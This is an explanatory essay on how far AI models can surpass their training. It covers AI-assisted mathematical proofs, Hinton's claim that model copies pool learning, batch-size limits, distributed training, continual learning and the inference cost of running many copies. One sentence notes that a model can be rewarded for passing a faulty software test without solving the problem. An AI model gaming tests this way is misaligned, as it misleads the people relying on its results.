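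That dependence has led some researchers to doubt that the method teaches models anything new. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but when both had up to hundreds of attempts per problem, the base models caught up and often solved more problems. This suggests that training made rare successes common but somewhat reduced the variety of the models' attempts.

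Even that could take a model well past its sources. If a proof has ten hard steps, a model that gets each step right once in 200 tries will essentially never complete it, while one that gets each right nine times in ten will complete it about a third of the time. Yue and colleagues also used far less training in their experiments than leading developers now do.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether a model can surpass its sources, because the training text cannot contain an accepted solution. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude.

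Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes how the work was divided. Alpöge chose to combine two quite different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the right analogous situation in the real problem. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Among other things, Claude suggested how many times to repeat a central construction. The letter's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general hypothesis.

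The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
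- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several separately written programs checked the proof itself.

Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument, provided that standard set theory is sound. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), the proof has 175,187 modules, and one checker processed all of it in under 28 minutes.

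The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts the result but thinks people misread it. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that AI could not have found the proof alone, because the proof depended on an exceptional mathematician's guidance, and on Lean and a library of more than two million lines that hundreds of people or more had built over years. Alpöge's letter supports the point about guidance. Marcus also wrote, two days after the release, that nobody had yet drawn new techniques from the proof, but the Lean and Mathlib communities refer to its new ideas, and Alpöge names some of them. A much shorter version, of 76,000 lines, appeared within five days and passed the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's checks, so most of the original length was not essential.

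People might also have reached a proof without AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared with other mathematicians a draft of about 900 pages, written without AI. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself said the draft was far from ready and had a number of problems. The Riemann proof shows that a mathematician and a model together did what no mathematician had managed in 167 years, and that the model supplied much of the difficult part.

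### The invariant subspace problem and the wider count

Less than two weeks later, a model solved a famous problem with much less human help. When a globe spins, the points on its axis stay on the axis. The axis is an example of an invariant subspace, a line or plane that a transformation maps into itself. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space has such a line, which lets mathematicians break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces. The open question was whether something similar always holds in Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space where lengths and angles are still defined.

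On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, a transformation of Hilbert space whose only closed invariant subspaces are the zero point and the whole space. The work is credited to an internal Claude model, and Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the formal proof from scratch, and three independent checkers accepted it. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built similar examples in a broader class of spaces in the 1980s, but the question for Hilbert space remained open. Two papers from 2023, one of them by Enflo, had claimed that no such example exists in Hilbert space.

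These successes are part of a wider pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The count includes problems solved by people with heavy AI assistance, so it measures what people and AI achieve together. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying a great many cases, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

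Famous successes are weak evidence of how often a model fails. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a better idea of the rate, using a release by OpenAI in October. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems, and it produced results on 372 of them, or 9%. It solved 63% of those in full and special cases of another 27%. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of an ordinary subscription's computing, very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech et al. consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. People chose the problems, but at that price a mathematician could have spent little time guiding each attempt.

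In mathematics, then, models can surpass the people and models they learned from. The reason is harder to identify because neither company has disclosed how it trained the models involved. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that part of the Riemann hypothesis's appeal was that a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new link between separate areas. Alpöge's letter describes bringing together a remarkable range of number theory, which suits a model that has read all of it. But many people and models had read that literature before. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning in the years before these results, which suggests that it made the difference, and proofs are ideal material for it.

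### The case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has long argued that imitation is the wrong basis for intelligence. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. On this view, a learner needs a goal and has to act, see the result and correct itself. Because a model that predicts text has no goal in the world, events there can't show that it was wrong.

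David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, developed the case with Sutton in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that high-quality human data is running out in key areas and cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. In their example, a system trained to reason like people of several centuries ago would have inherited their mistaken physics and could not have corrected it without running experiments. They propose that AI systems learn over months or years from their own actions, with rewards based on measurements such as a person's heart rate, a student's exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

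AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaGo Zero had gone further in 2017, when it learned Go entirely by playing against itself. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion.

The results of 2026 support Silver and Sutton's view of what takes a system beyond human ability. They give less support to Sutton's view that a language model is a poor place to start. Go has simple rules and a clear winner, so a program can begin with random moves and still win half its games against itself. Random text would never prove a theorem, but imitation gave models enough skill in mathematics to succeed occasionally, and rewards could then build on that skill. Current models also lack the ability to update their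 weights as they work, which Sutton considers essential.

### How far do these gains carry?

Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Marcus compares the proof to IBM's computer Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess, and notes that formal checking is easy in mathematics and hard almost everywhere else. Williams leaves both possibilities open and imagines models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky and Marcus agree that AI succeeds at tasks whose results can be tested, but they disagree about how many tasks are like that.

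A useful reward has to be accurate, arrive quickly and take few resources to produce. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, meets all three conditions. It is almost impossible to get a false proof past it, and it can check even an enormous proof within an hour. Software tests are nearly as fast but less reliable, and a model that passes a faulty test without solving the problem still gets the reward. A drug trial can take years. Some tasks also can't be repeated for practice. A model can attempt one theorem ten thousand times in a day, but a couple can try only one seating plan at their wedding.

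Computer security is one field where results can be tested by running a program. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) finds that AI tools are credited with most of the additional flaws disclosed this year in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used open-source projects, but with only a small share of the increase in the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products. The number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has also grown much more slowly than the number found, so a large rise in output can overstate the practical effect even where checking is easy.

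When no program can judge the result, developers can train the model with ratings from people, or from models trained to predict those ratings. The model can learn to write a better legal argument than its raters could, because recognizing a good argument is easier than composing one. But the raters' judgment still limits what the model can learn. If two arguments look equally good to them, they give both the same rating even if one is better, and they rate a persuasive mistake as highly as a correct claim.

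Training on checkable problems might also teach general habits, such as trying another approach or looking for errors, that help with everything else. The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, which supports the idea, although whether the player has won is still checkable. However, the evaluations that models designed for METR were useless, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

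## Can copies of a model pool what each has learned?

Geoffrey Hinton argues that copies of a neural network can pool what each has learned by exchanging the changes in their weights, so one copy does not have to relearn what another has learned. People can pass on a skill only by talking, writing or demonstrating, and the other person then has to learn it too.

Hinton came to this view through a failed project. In his last years at Google, he tried to run language models on analog hardware, which would need far less electricity. He recalled on a 2024 podcast, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, that he never made it work but that the attempt taught him to appreciate digital computers. He told Jon Stewart in an October 2025 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, that by early 2023 he had concluded that digital computers run neural networks better than brains do "because they can share better".

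### Mortal and immortal knowledge

Digital computers follow instructions exactly, so the same weights give the same results on any suitable machine. Analog devices all differ slightly. A learning method that used very little power would exploit the quirks of its own device, so what it learned would be useless on any other. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware.

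Hinton's main example is the brain. A complete record of the connection strengths in one brain would not help another person, whose neurons behave and connect differently. A pupil can instead adjust until they would have said what the teacher said, which Hinton compares to distillation.

A thousand identical copies of a model can each read a different part of the internet and calculate how their weights should change. If every copy then applies the average of those changes, the copies stay identical, and each benefits from text it never read.

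Hinton estimates that a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits of information and that people exchange perhaps 10 bits a second. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits". That equals ten billion sentences, or about 3,200 years of continuous talk. His estimates of the overall advantage are rough. In a June 2025 interview on The Singju Post, he said that digital systems are billions of times better at sharing information, but the abstract of a lecture he gave that month, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, gives the figure as millions.

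### The price in energy

Hinton concedes that digital computation needs a lot of energy and precisely made hardware. On the Sana podcast he said a machine uses "like a megawatt", compared with 30 watts for a brain. Physiologists usually estimate that the brain uses about 20 watts. A server with eight Nvidia H100 processors, a common machine for running large models, draws up to about 10 kilowatts, as much as 500 brains.

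That server answers many people at once, though, so energy per answer is a fairer measure. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If a person needed ten minutes to write the same answer, their brain alone would use about 14 times as much energy. Long reasoning tasks use far more energy than a median prompt, so for some of them the model may use more than the brain.

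Training a large model clearly takes more energy than a brain uses in a lifetime. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million processor-hours on processors rated at 700 watts, which is up to 21.6 gigawatt-hours before cooling. A brain uses about 10.5 megawatt-hours in sixty years, so training this one model took roughly as much energy as 2,000 brains use in that time. Copying the model spreads that energy use over all its users.

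### Why averaging works

Researchers call the list of slopes that training follows, one for each weight, the gradient. The gradient for a batch of text is the average of the gradients for its separate examples. Let K copies have the same weights, w, and let each read n examples. Copy k gets

gₖ = (1/n) × (sum of the gradients at w for its n examples)

and the average over all the copies is

(g₁ + … + g_K) / K = (1/Kn) × (sum of the gradients at w for all Kn examples)

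The average of the copies' gradients is the same gradient that one copy would have found by reading all the examples. Suppose a model has a single weight w, now at 0, and the penalty for an example x is ½(w − x)², whose slope is w − x. One copy reads the examples 1 and 3 and gets an average slope of −2. Another reads 5 and 7 and gets −6. Their average is −4, the same as the average slope over all four examples.

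The method works only if all the copies start with the same weights and combine their gradients before any copy changes. Conventional training meets both conditions. As *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) describes it, all the machines in a data centre work from a single version of the model and update it together after each batch. Hinton's account therefore accurately describes how developers train one model quickly, but the "copies" have no separate experience beyond the batch they have just read.

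### When more copies stop helping

Each copy's gradient is an estimate from a sample of text, much as a poll is an estimate from a sample of voters. Averaging K independent estimates divides the variance of the random error by K. Once the error is small, further copies mostly confirm a direction that was already clear. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this in 2018 with a simplified formula:

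progress per update = best possible progress / (1 + B₀/B)

B is the batch size, and B₀ is the batch size at which an update makes half the best possible progress. An update makes 91% of the best possible progress when B is ten times B₀, and 99% when B is a hundred times B₀. Going from ten to a hundred times B₀ therefore takes ten times as much data per update but yields only 9% more progress.

The critical batch size is the point beyond which larger batches start to waste data. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it for two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took saved versions from different stages of training, trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. The critical size was similar for both models. It was near zero at the start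 of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each). McCandlish's team had proposed a shortcut for estimating it from how much gradients vary between examples, but the estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude.

Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model with a batch size that doubled twice during training. This run used 43% fewer updates than the original and reached a slightly lower loss.

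The limit depends mainly on the amount of training data and much less on model size, as Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as a formula, with both quantities in tokens:

critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

For D = 15 trillion, it predicts a batch of 36 million tokens, so training would take about 420,000 updates that have to happen one after another. If each copy read one 4,096-token document per update, about 8,700 copies would fill the batch. A million copies could read far more text, but they would not learn much faster. This is a long extrapolation, since the experiments in that paper used at most 152 billion tokens.

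Better training methods can raise the limit. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports experiments with batches of 50 and 75 million tokens. Muon, a newer rule for turning gradients into weight changes, kept giving better results as batches grew, while the standard rule, AdamW, did not. The result held in runs of up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a twelfth of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

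### What the trillion bits contain

A trillion bits of weight changes hold much less than a trillion bits of new knowledge. Every copy already has the old weights, so the change depends only on the text the copies have just read and can't contain more information than that text. At a loss of 1.9, a token carries about 2.7 bits that the model could not predict. A batch of 17 million tokens carries about 46 million bits, roughly 1/20,000 of Hinton's figure. At his 100 bits per sentence, that is still 460,000 sentences, or 53 days of nonstop talking.

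Sharing the changes to the weights saves each copy from having to process all the text, though sending the text would take less bandwidth. People have no equivalent, so someone who borrows a thousand books from a library still has to read them.

Averaging also weakens rare lessons. If one copy in a thousand reads about a newly discovered drug interaction, the resulting change to its weights is averaged down to a thousandth of its size. The copies may learn little from it, as they may from a passage that appears only once in the training text. Hinton said on Sana's podcast that after sharing, "they all know what all the others learned." This is roughly true of patterns that many copies encounter, but it overstates how well they share something that only one has found.

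### Copies that have drifted apart

If copies train separately, their weights differ, and the proof above no longer applies. Averaging the weights can then do harm, even in a model with only one weight. Suppose the penalty on one copy's data is 9w² and the penalty on another's is (w − 10)². Trained separately, the first copy ends at w = 0 and the second at w = 10. Their average, w = 5, has a total penalty of 250 on both sets of data. The first copy alone has a total of 100, and the best possible weight, w = 1, has a total of 90. A plain average counts both copies equally, even though the first copy's data constrain the weight much more tightly.

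Copies that never shared any training have a worse problem, because they can store the same skill in different places. For example, a network with two internal units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, y). In one version, the network adds the output of unit 1, which handles x, and subtracts the output of unit 2, which handles y. A second version swaps the units and behaves identically. Averaging the two versions' weights makes both units respond to a mixture of x and y and sets both output weights to (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

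Shared early training largely prevents the harm that averaging two copies of a model can do. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues reported in 2020 that averaging two copies of an image classifier did no harm if the copies had trained as a single model for long enough before being split. The shared period was the first 3% of training for a small network and the first 20% for a larger one.

Developers now merge models deliberately. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one pre-trained image model 72 times, with different settings. The best single version classified 80.38% of test images correctly, and a model made by averaging the weights of all 72 classified 79.97% correctly. Adding a version to the average only if it improved accuracy on separate images raised the figure to 81.03%. Cohere used merging to build its language model Command A in 2025, training separate versions for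 areas such as programming and mathematics and then combining their weights. Cohere's method is closer to what Hinton describes, since each version had learned something different. But the developers chose which versions to combine and tested the result, and a merge without those checks can easily lose more ability than it gains.

### Training across distant sites

Conventional training exchanges gradients after every batch. For a model with a trillion parameters, a trillion 16-bit numbers come to 2 terabytes, which take 160 seconds to cross a 100-gigabit connection. Distant data centres would spend most of their time waiting. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets the copies drift for a while and then brings them back together:

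1. Each site starts with the same weights and its own share of the data.
2. It trains alone for many updates, often hundreds.
3. The sites average the total changes that they have made.
4. A second training rule applies the average change to the starting weights, and every site continues from the result.

*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that, in published experiments, DiLoCo matched the loss of conventional training with up to eight copies. The paper also cites DiLoCo's use with up to 500 times less communication and on models of up to 10 billion parameters. According to the paper, researchers have mostly compared losses and know much less about how the models perform on tests after fine-tuning.

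*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats each exchange as a small model merge. With few copies, DiLoCo can beat conventional training. For the same total compute, its results get worse as developers add copies or let them train alone for longer, as one would expect if drift is the cause. The copies don't have to match perfectly after each exchange. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact averaging with an approximate version and finds that training can come close to DiLoCo's results if disagreement between the copies stays low. This version is also less disrupted by failed connections.

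Larger runs have followed. In March 2026, the Covenant-72B project reported that it had trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the ordinary internet, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It is still uncertain how much extra compute the largest models would need if they were trained this way. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates this with a simulator and finds that splitting a run between sites requires very little extra compute, unless there are many sites with limited memory and slow connections.

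### What happens after release

Copies of a chatbot that are talking to different people don't pool what they learn, because their weights normally stay fixed. If one copy discovers an undocumented fault in a software library during a long session, the others don't learn of it. They can benefit if someone saves a note where they can find it, or if the developer includes the session in later training, though the results may take months to reach users.

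Hinton gives one technical reason for this on Sana's podcast. Processors are most efficient when they run many people's text through the same weights at once, and they can't do that if each conversation changes the weights. He thinks brains do make such temporary changes, so someone who has just heard "cucumber" will recognise the word more easily in noise five minutes later. Another reason for caution is that a model trained on one customer's private documents might reveal them to another, and a model that keeps changing may no longer behave as it did in safety tests. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch, after users had taught it to post abuse.

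Some products pool what they learn in use. Google's Gboard keyboard improves its word predictions by training small models on people's phones and averaging the changes. The coding company Cursor described a faster system in September 2025. Its model for suggesting edits handled over 400 million requests a day, and the company trained new versions several times a day on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Accepting an edit is an immediate and fairly reliable signal of whether the suggestion was useful, which a conversation about a legal dispute or a medical symptom rarely provides.

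### New learning can erase old skills

Continual learning means adding knowledge to a model over time without retraining it from scratch. Its main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated in 1989 with a small network that lost one set of addition facts as it learned another. Each update follows the gradient of the current batch, so a batch that contains only new material can degrade old skills that depend on the same weights.

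Training a model on new facts can make it lose much of what it knew before. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on general questions that it could answer before. Its score fell by 89% when training could change every weight, and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. The researchers then tried a model with a large bank of memory slots, and changed only the slots that it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. This model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by 11%.

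Mixing old text into the new is a simpler way to limit forgetting. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues found that a model given further training could match one retrained on all the old and new text if 5% of the text in that further training was old, or 25% when the new text was in another language. This suits a developer who has the original data and can run a large training job much better than it suits a single deployed copy.

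How much a model forgets also depends on how it learns. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on written examples, for the same improvement on a new task. They attribute this to the model learning from its own attempts, which keeps it closer to its previous behaviour. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a January 2026 paper by Shenfeld and another team, applied the idea to learning from demonstrations. The model is trained to respond without a demonstration the way it responds with one in its context window. One model learned several skills in succession this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

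Learning a few skills in succession is much easier than absorbing millions of conversations, some of them wrong and some malicious. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), from MIT, describes a model trained to write its own study notes on a passage and then update its weights from them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the model studied more passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones declined.

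## How many copies can run at once, and what does each cost?

A developer can copy a model by copying a file. A trillion weights stored at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary solid-state drive and can be sent over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 40 seconds. Running the model is far more expensive, because generating each token uses a large share of the weights and an ordinary drive can't supply them quickly enough. The weights must be held in very fast memory attached to specialised chips, and a machine with enough of both to serve many people costs millions of dollars.

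Once a model's weights are in memory, hundreds of conversations can use them at the same time, each with its own context window. Starting another copy therefore doesn't require duplicating the weights. The number of copies that can run at once depends on how many conversations the hardware can keep going at a useful speed.

### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example in which Kimi K2.6 runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Kimi K2.6 is an open model with a trillion parameters, and it uses 32 billion of them for each token. Each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 tokens back.

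The rack first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process them together, fetching each weight from memory once and using it on thousands of tokens. The model also stores intermediate results for each token, which it uses when processing later tokens. These stored results, called the KV cache (for "keys and values"), take up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens.

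The chips can calculate and move data at the same time, so whichever job takes longer sets the pace. The arithmetic for one user's prompt takes about 1 millisecond. Reading the weights takes

500 GB ÷ 576 TB per second ≈ 0.87 milliseconds

With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 100 milliseconds, but the hardware still reads the weights only once for all of them. Arithmetic is therefore the limit during prefill.

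Writing the answer, a stage called decoding, is different because the model can't compute each token until it has the one before. The rack has to read the weights again for each token, and a thousand readings take about 0.87 seconds. The arithmetic for one user's answer takes about half a millisecond in total, so with a single user the processors would spend almost all their time waiting for data.

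The remedy is to write many users' answers together, so that each reading of the weights produces one token for everybody. Each user adds only about half a millisecond of reading over the whole answer, for their own KV cache. The rack can also use its idle processors to start on the next users' prompts. For B users, the time to deliver 1,000 tokens to each is then the larger of two quantities:

time in milliseconds ≈ max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B)

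The first is the arithmetic for both stages, and the second is the movement of data. The formula gives:

| Users at once | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 19,000 | 28.5 s | 667,000 | 35 |

(The first row is too slow, because a rack with one user would fetch only the weights that user's tokens need.)

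Beyond about 870 users, the rack's total output stops rising because arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and every extra user slows down the others. The same rack can run 870 fast copies or 19,000 slow ones, so a count of copies means little without a speed. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens per second as a rough minimum for comfortable use.

Speculative decoding also gets more tokens out of each reading of the weights. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match what it would have generated. This roughly triples decoding speed and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 once prefill is included.

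Real machines fall short of these ideal figures. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. With speculative decoding included, these lower speeds cut the estimate for one rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

### Longer contexts mean fewer copies

With prompts of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 130 users instead of 870, because there is more text to process and the work of comparing tokens with one another grows with the square of the length. The KV cache also grows, to about 4.5 gigabytes per copy at 128,000 tokens. With 110 such copies, the system has to read as much data from the caches as from the weights.

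Epoch AI scaled its estimate up to all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million of them, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Dividing the results by 35 tokens per second gives the number of copies these chips could run:

| Prompt length | Output worldwide, tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
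| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

Kimi K2.6 scores about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so each copy would be about as capable as a frontier model from August 2025.

The bottom row is probably too low for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps. Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange in which the model reads all 128,000 tokens from scratch, but an agent mostly sends back text that the model has already processed. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduces a test based on long coding sessions in which the cache already holds more than 95% of the text. Keeping the cache avoids most of the prefill but takes up scarce memory between steps.

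### What an hour of running costs

At 35 tokens per second, a copy writes 126,000 tokens an hour. The cost of those tokens must include the input, which for an agent is much larger than the output. Epoch AI estimated what a reported allowance of $300 a day for some of Apple's software engineers would buy, assuming 25 tokens of input for each token of output and 80% of the input already in the cache. The allowance would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. That is $60 or $12 per million output tokens, including input, so an hour of continuous writing costs about $7.60 with Claude and $1.50 with Kimi.

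An hour of a model's running time is not equivalent to an hour of human work. In October 2025, Epoch AI analyzed software tasks from METR that take a skilled person an hour. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens per task, which cost $1 to $10 at the list price for output, while a software engineer would cost $50 to $100. These figures leave out failed attempts and the time someone spends checking the result. If half the attempts failed, each success would cost $2 to $20, and the model would still be cheaper as long as checking was quick.

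The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Prices for the newest models have not fallen in the same way. GPT-5.5 costs about $30 per million output tokens, three times as much as GPT-5. A buyer can run many more copies each year for the same money if last year's ability is enough, but may not be able to if they always want the best model.

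### Counting "digital workers"

The October 2025 analysis also estimated how many workers' worth of output OpenAI could produce. Epoch AI began with the number of tokens per day, which it reached by two routes:

- **Hardware.** OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference (the H100 chip serves as a unit of computing power). They could do about 10^25 operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that makes roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
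- **Usage.** ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other companies' software, that makes 20 trillion tokens.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. The next step was to decide how many tokens equal a person's working day. People think at about 380 words a minute by one estimate, which over eight hours comes to some 240,000 tokens:

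19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. The METR tasks allow a more direct comparison. If GPT-5 needs 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour of a person's work, it needs 0.8 to 8 million for a day's work:

19 trillion ÷ 8 million ≈ 2.4 million workers

19 trillion ÷ 0.8 million ≈ 24 million workers

Epoch AI combined the approaches into a median of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

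Most of the disagreement is about how much human work a token represents. A copy that writes 35 tokens per second without stopping produces about 3 million tokens a day. That equals the work of almost 13 people if tokens are converted using human thinking speed, or 0.4 to 4 people using METR's figures. The METR figures are better evidence because they come from finished tasks, but those tasks all involve software, and the conversion could be very different for other work. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than one would expect from a person's thinking time.

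An older method divides the available computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day could run about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI writes that this is about 500 times below its own estimate, but its published median of 7 million is only 60 to 70 times larger. Even this ratio is too high, because the brain method assumes minds that run around the clock, while the other two methods assume eight-hour days. With eight-hour days, the same hardware could run about 350,000 workers, and the ratio falls to 20.

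The methods disagree because GPT-5 uses so little arithmetic per token. To write at the speed of human thought, about 8 tokens per second, it uses 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, at least 200 times fewer than the brain figure. The brain figure is little better than a guess. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy gives a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, which would put the number of brains between about 1,200 and 12 million.

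### How fast the number is growing

The October 2025 estimate is now more than a year old. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by Epoch AI, uses chip sales and an index of each chip's performance to estimate how quickly the world's capacity to run agents has grown. Epoch AI separately estimated that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year. If either rate has held since October 2025, the median estimate of 7 million workers would have grown to roughly 30 million by October 2026. This assumes OpenAI still runs a model of GPT-5's size that uses as many tokens per task. Its newer models may well be larger, and agents now work with longer contexts, so the real number could be a good deal lower.

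*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) forecasts the number of running sessions instead of tokens. It starts from the fast memory that manufacturers are expected to ship from 2025 through 2027, because its supply limits how many AI chips can be made. The resulting chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. An agent running day and night works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a full-time employee's 40, so these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million employees. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. The comparison with employees counts only hours, not how much an agent gets done in an hour, and the estimate leaves out delays in building data centres.

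In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that inference capacity was growing by 3.4 times a year. In November it reported 4.6 times, but the two figures measure different things. The May figure is a projection for a fixed model and a fixed prompt length. Memory speed was growing by 4.1 times a year and arithmetic by 3.4, and Epoch AI expected the slower of the two to limit growth. The November figure measures past growth, over one year, in capacity for agents' work. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index behind this figure, which counts memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. Newer chips had improved most in memory and connections. Over the same year, the capacity of the world's chips for 8-bit arithmetic grew by only 2.6 times, so the amount of agent work per unit of arithmetic rose by about 77%.

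That explains much but not all of the difference, since the two estimates also differ for arithmetic, at 3.4 and 2.6, presumably because they cover different chips, periods or number formats. The November figure is more relevant to the number of agents, though a single year is a short record to extrapolate from.

### Is demand growing faster?

The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and so has the estimated total for all providers. If demand for a given size of model grew that fast while supply grew 3.4-fold a year, the ratio of demand to supply would grow 2.9-fold each year.

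How soon demand catches up with supply depends on where demand starts. Epoch AI considered what would happen if every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 14 million people, used it as much as Meta's staff do or as much as Apple's allowance permits. They would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The world's newest Nvidia chips could supply 6 billion a second if prompts were 25,000 tokens long. At these growth rates, demand would overtake supply in about five months from the high estimate and in a little over three years from the low one. With supply growing by 4.6 times, it would take six months from the high estimate and more than four years from the low one. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the high estimate is already eight times the supply.

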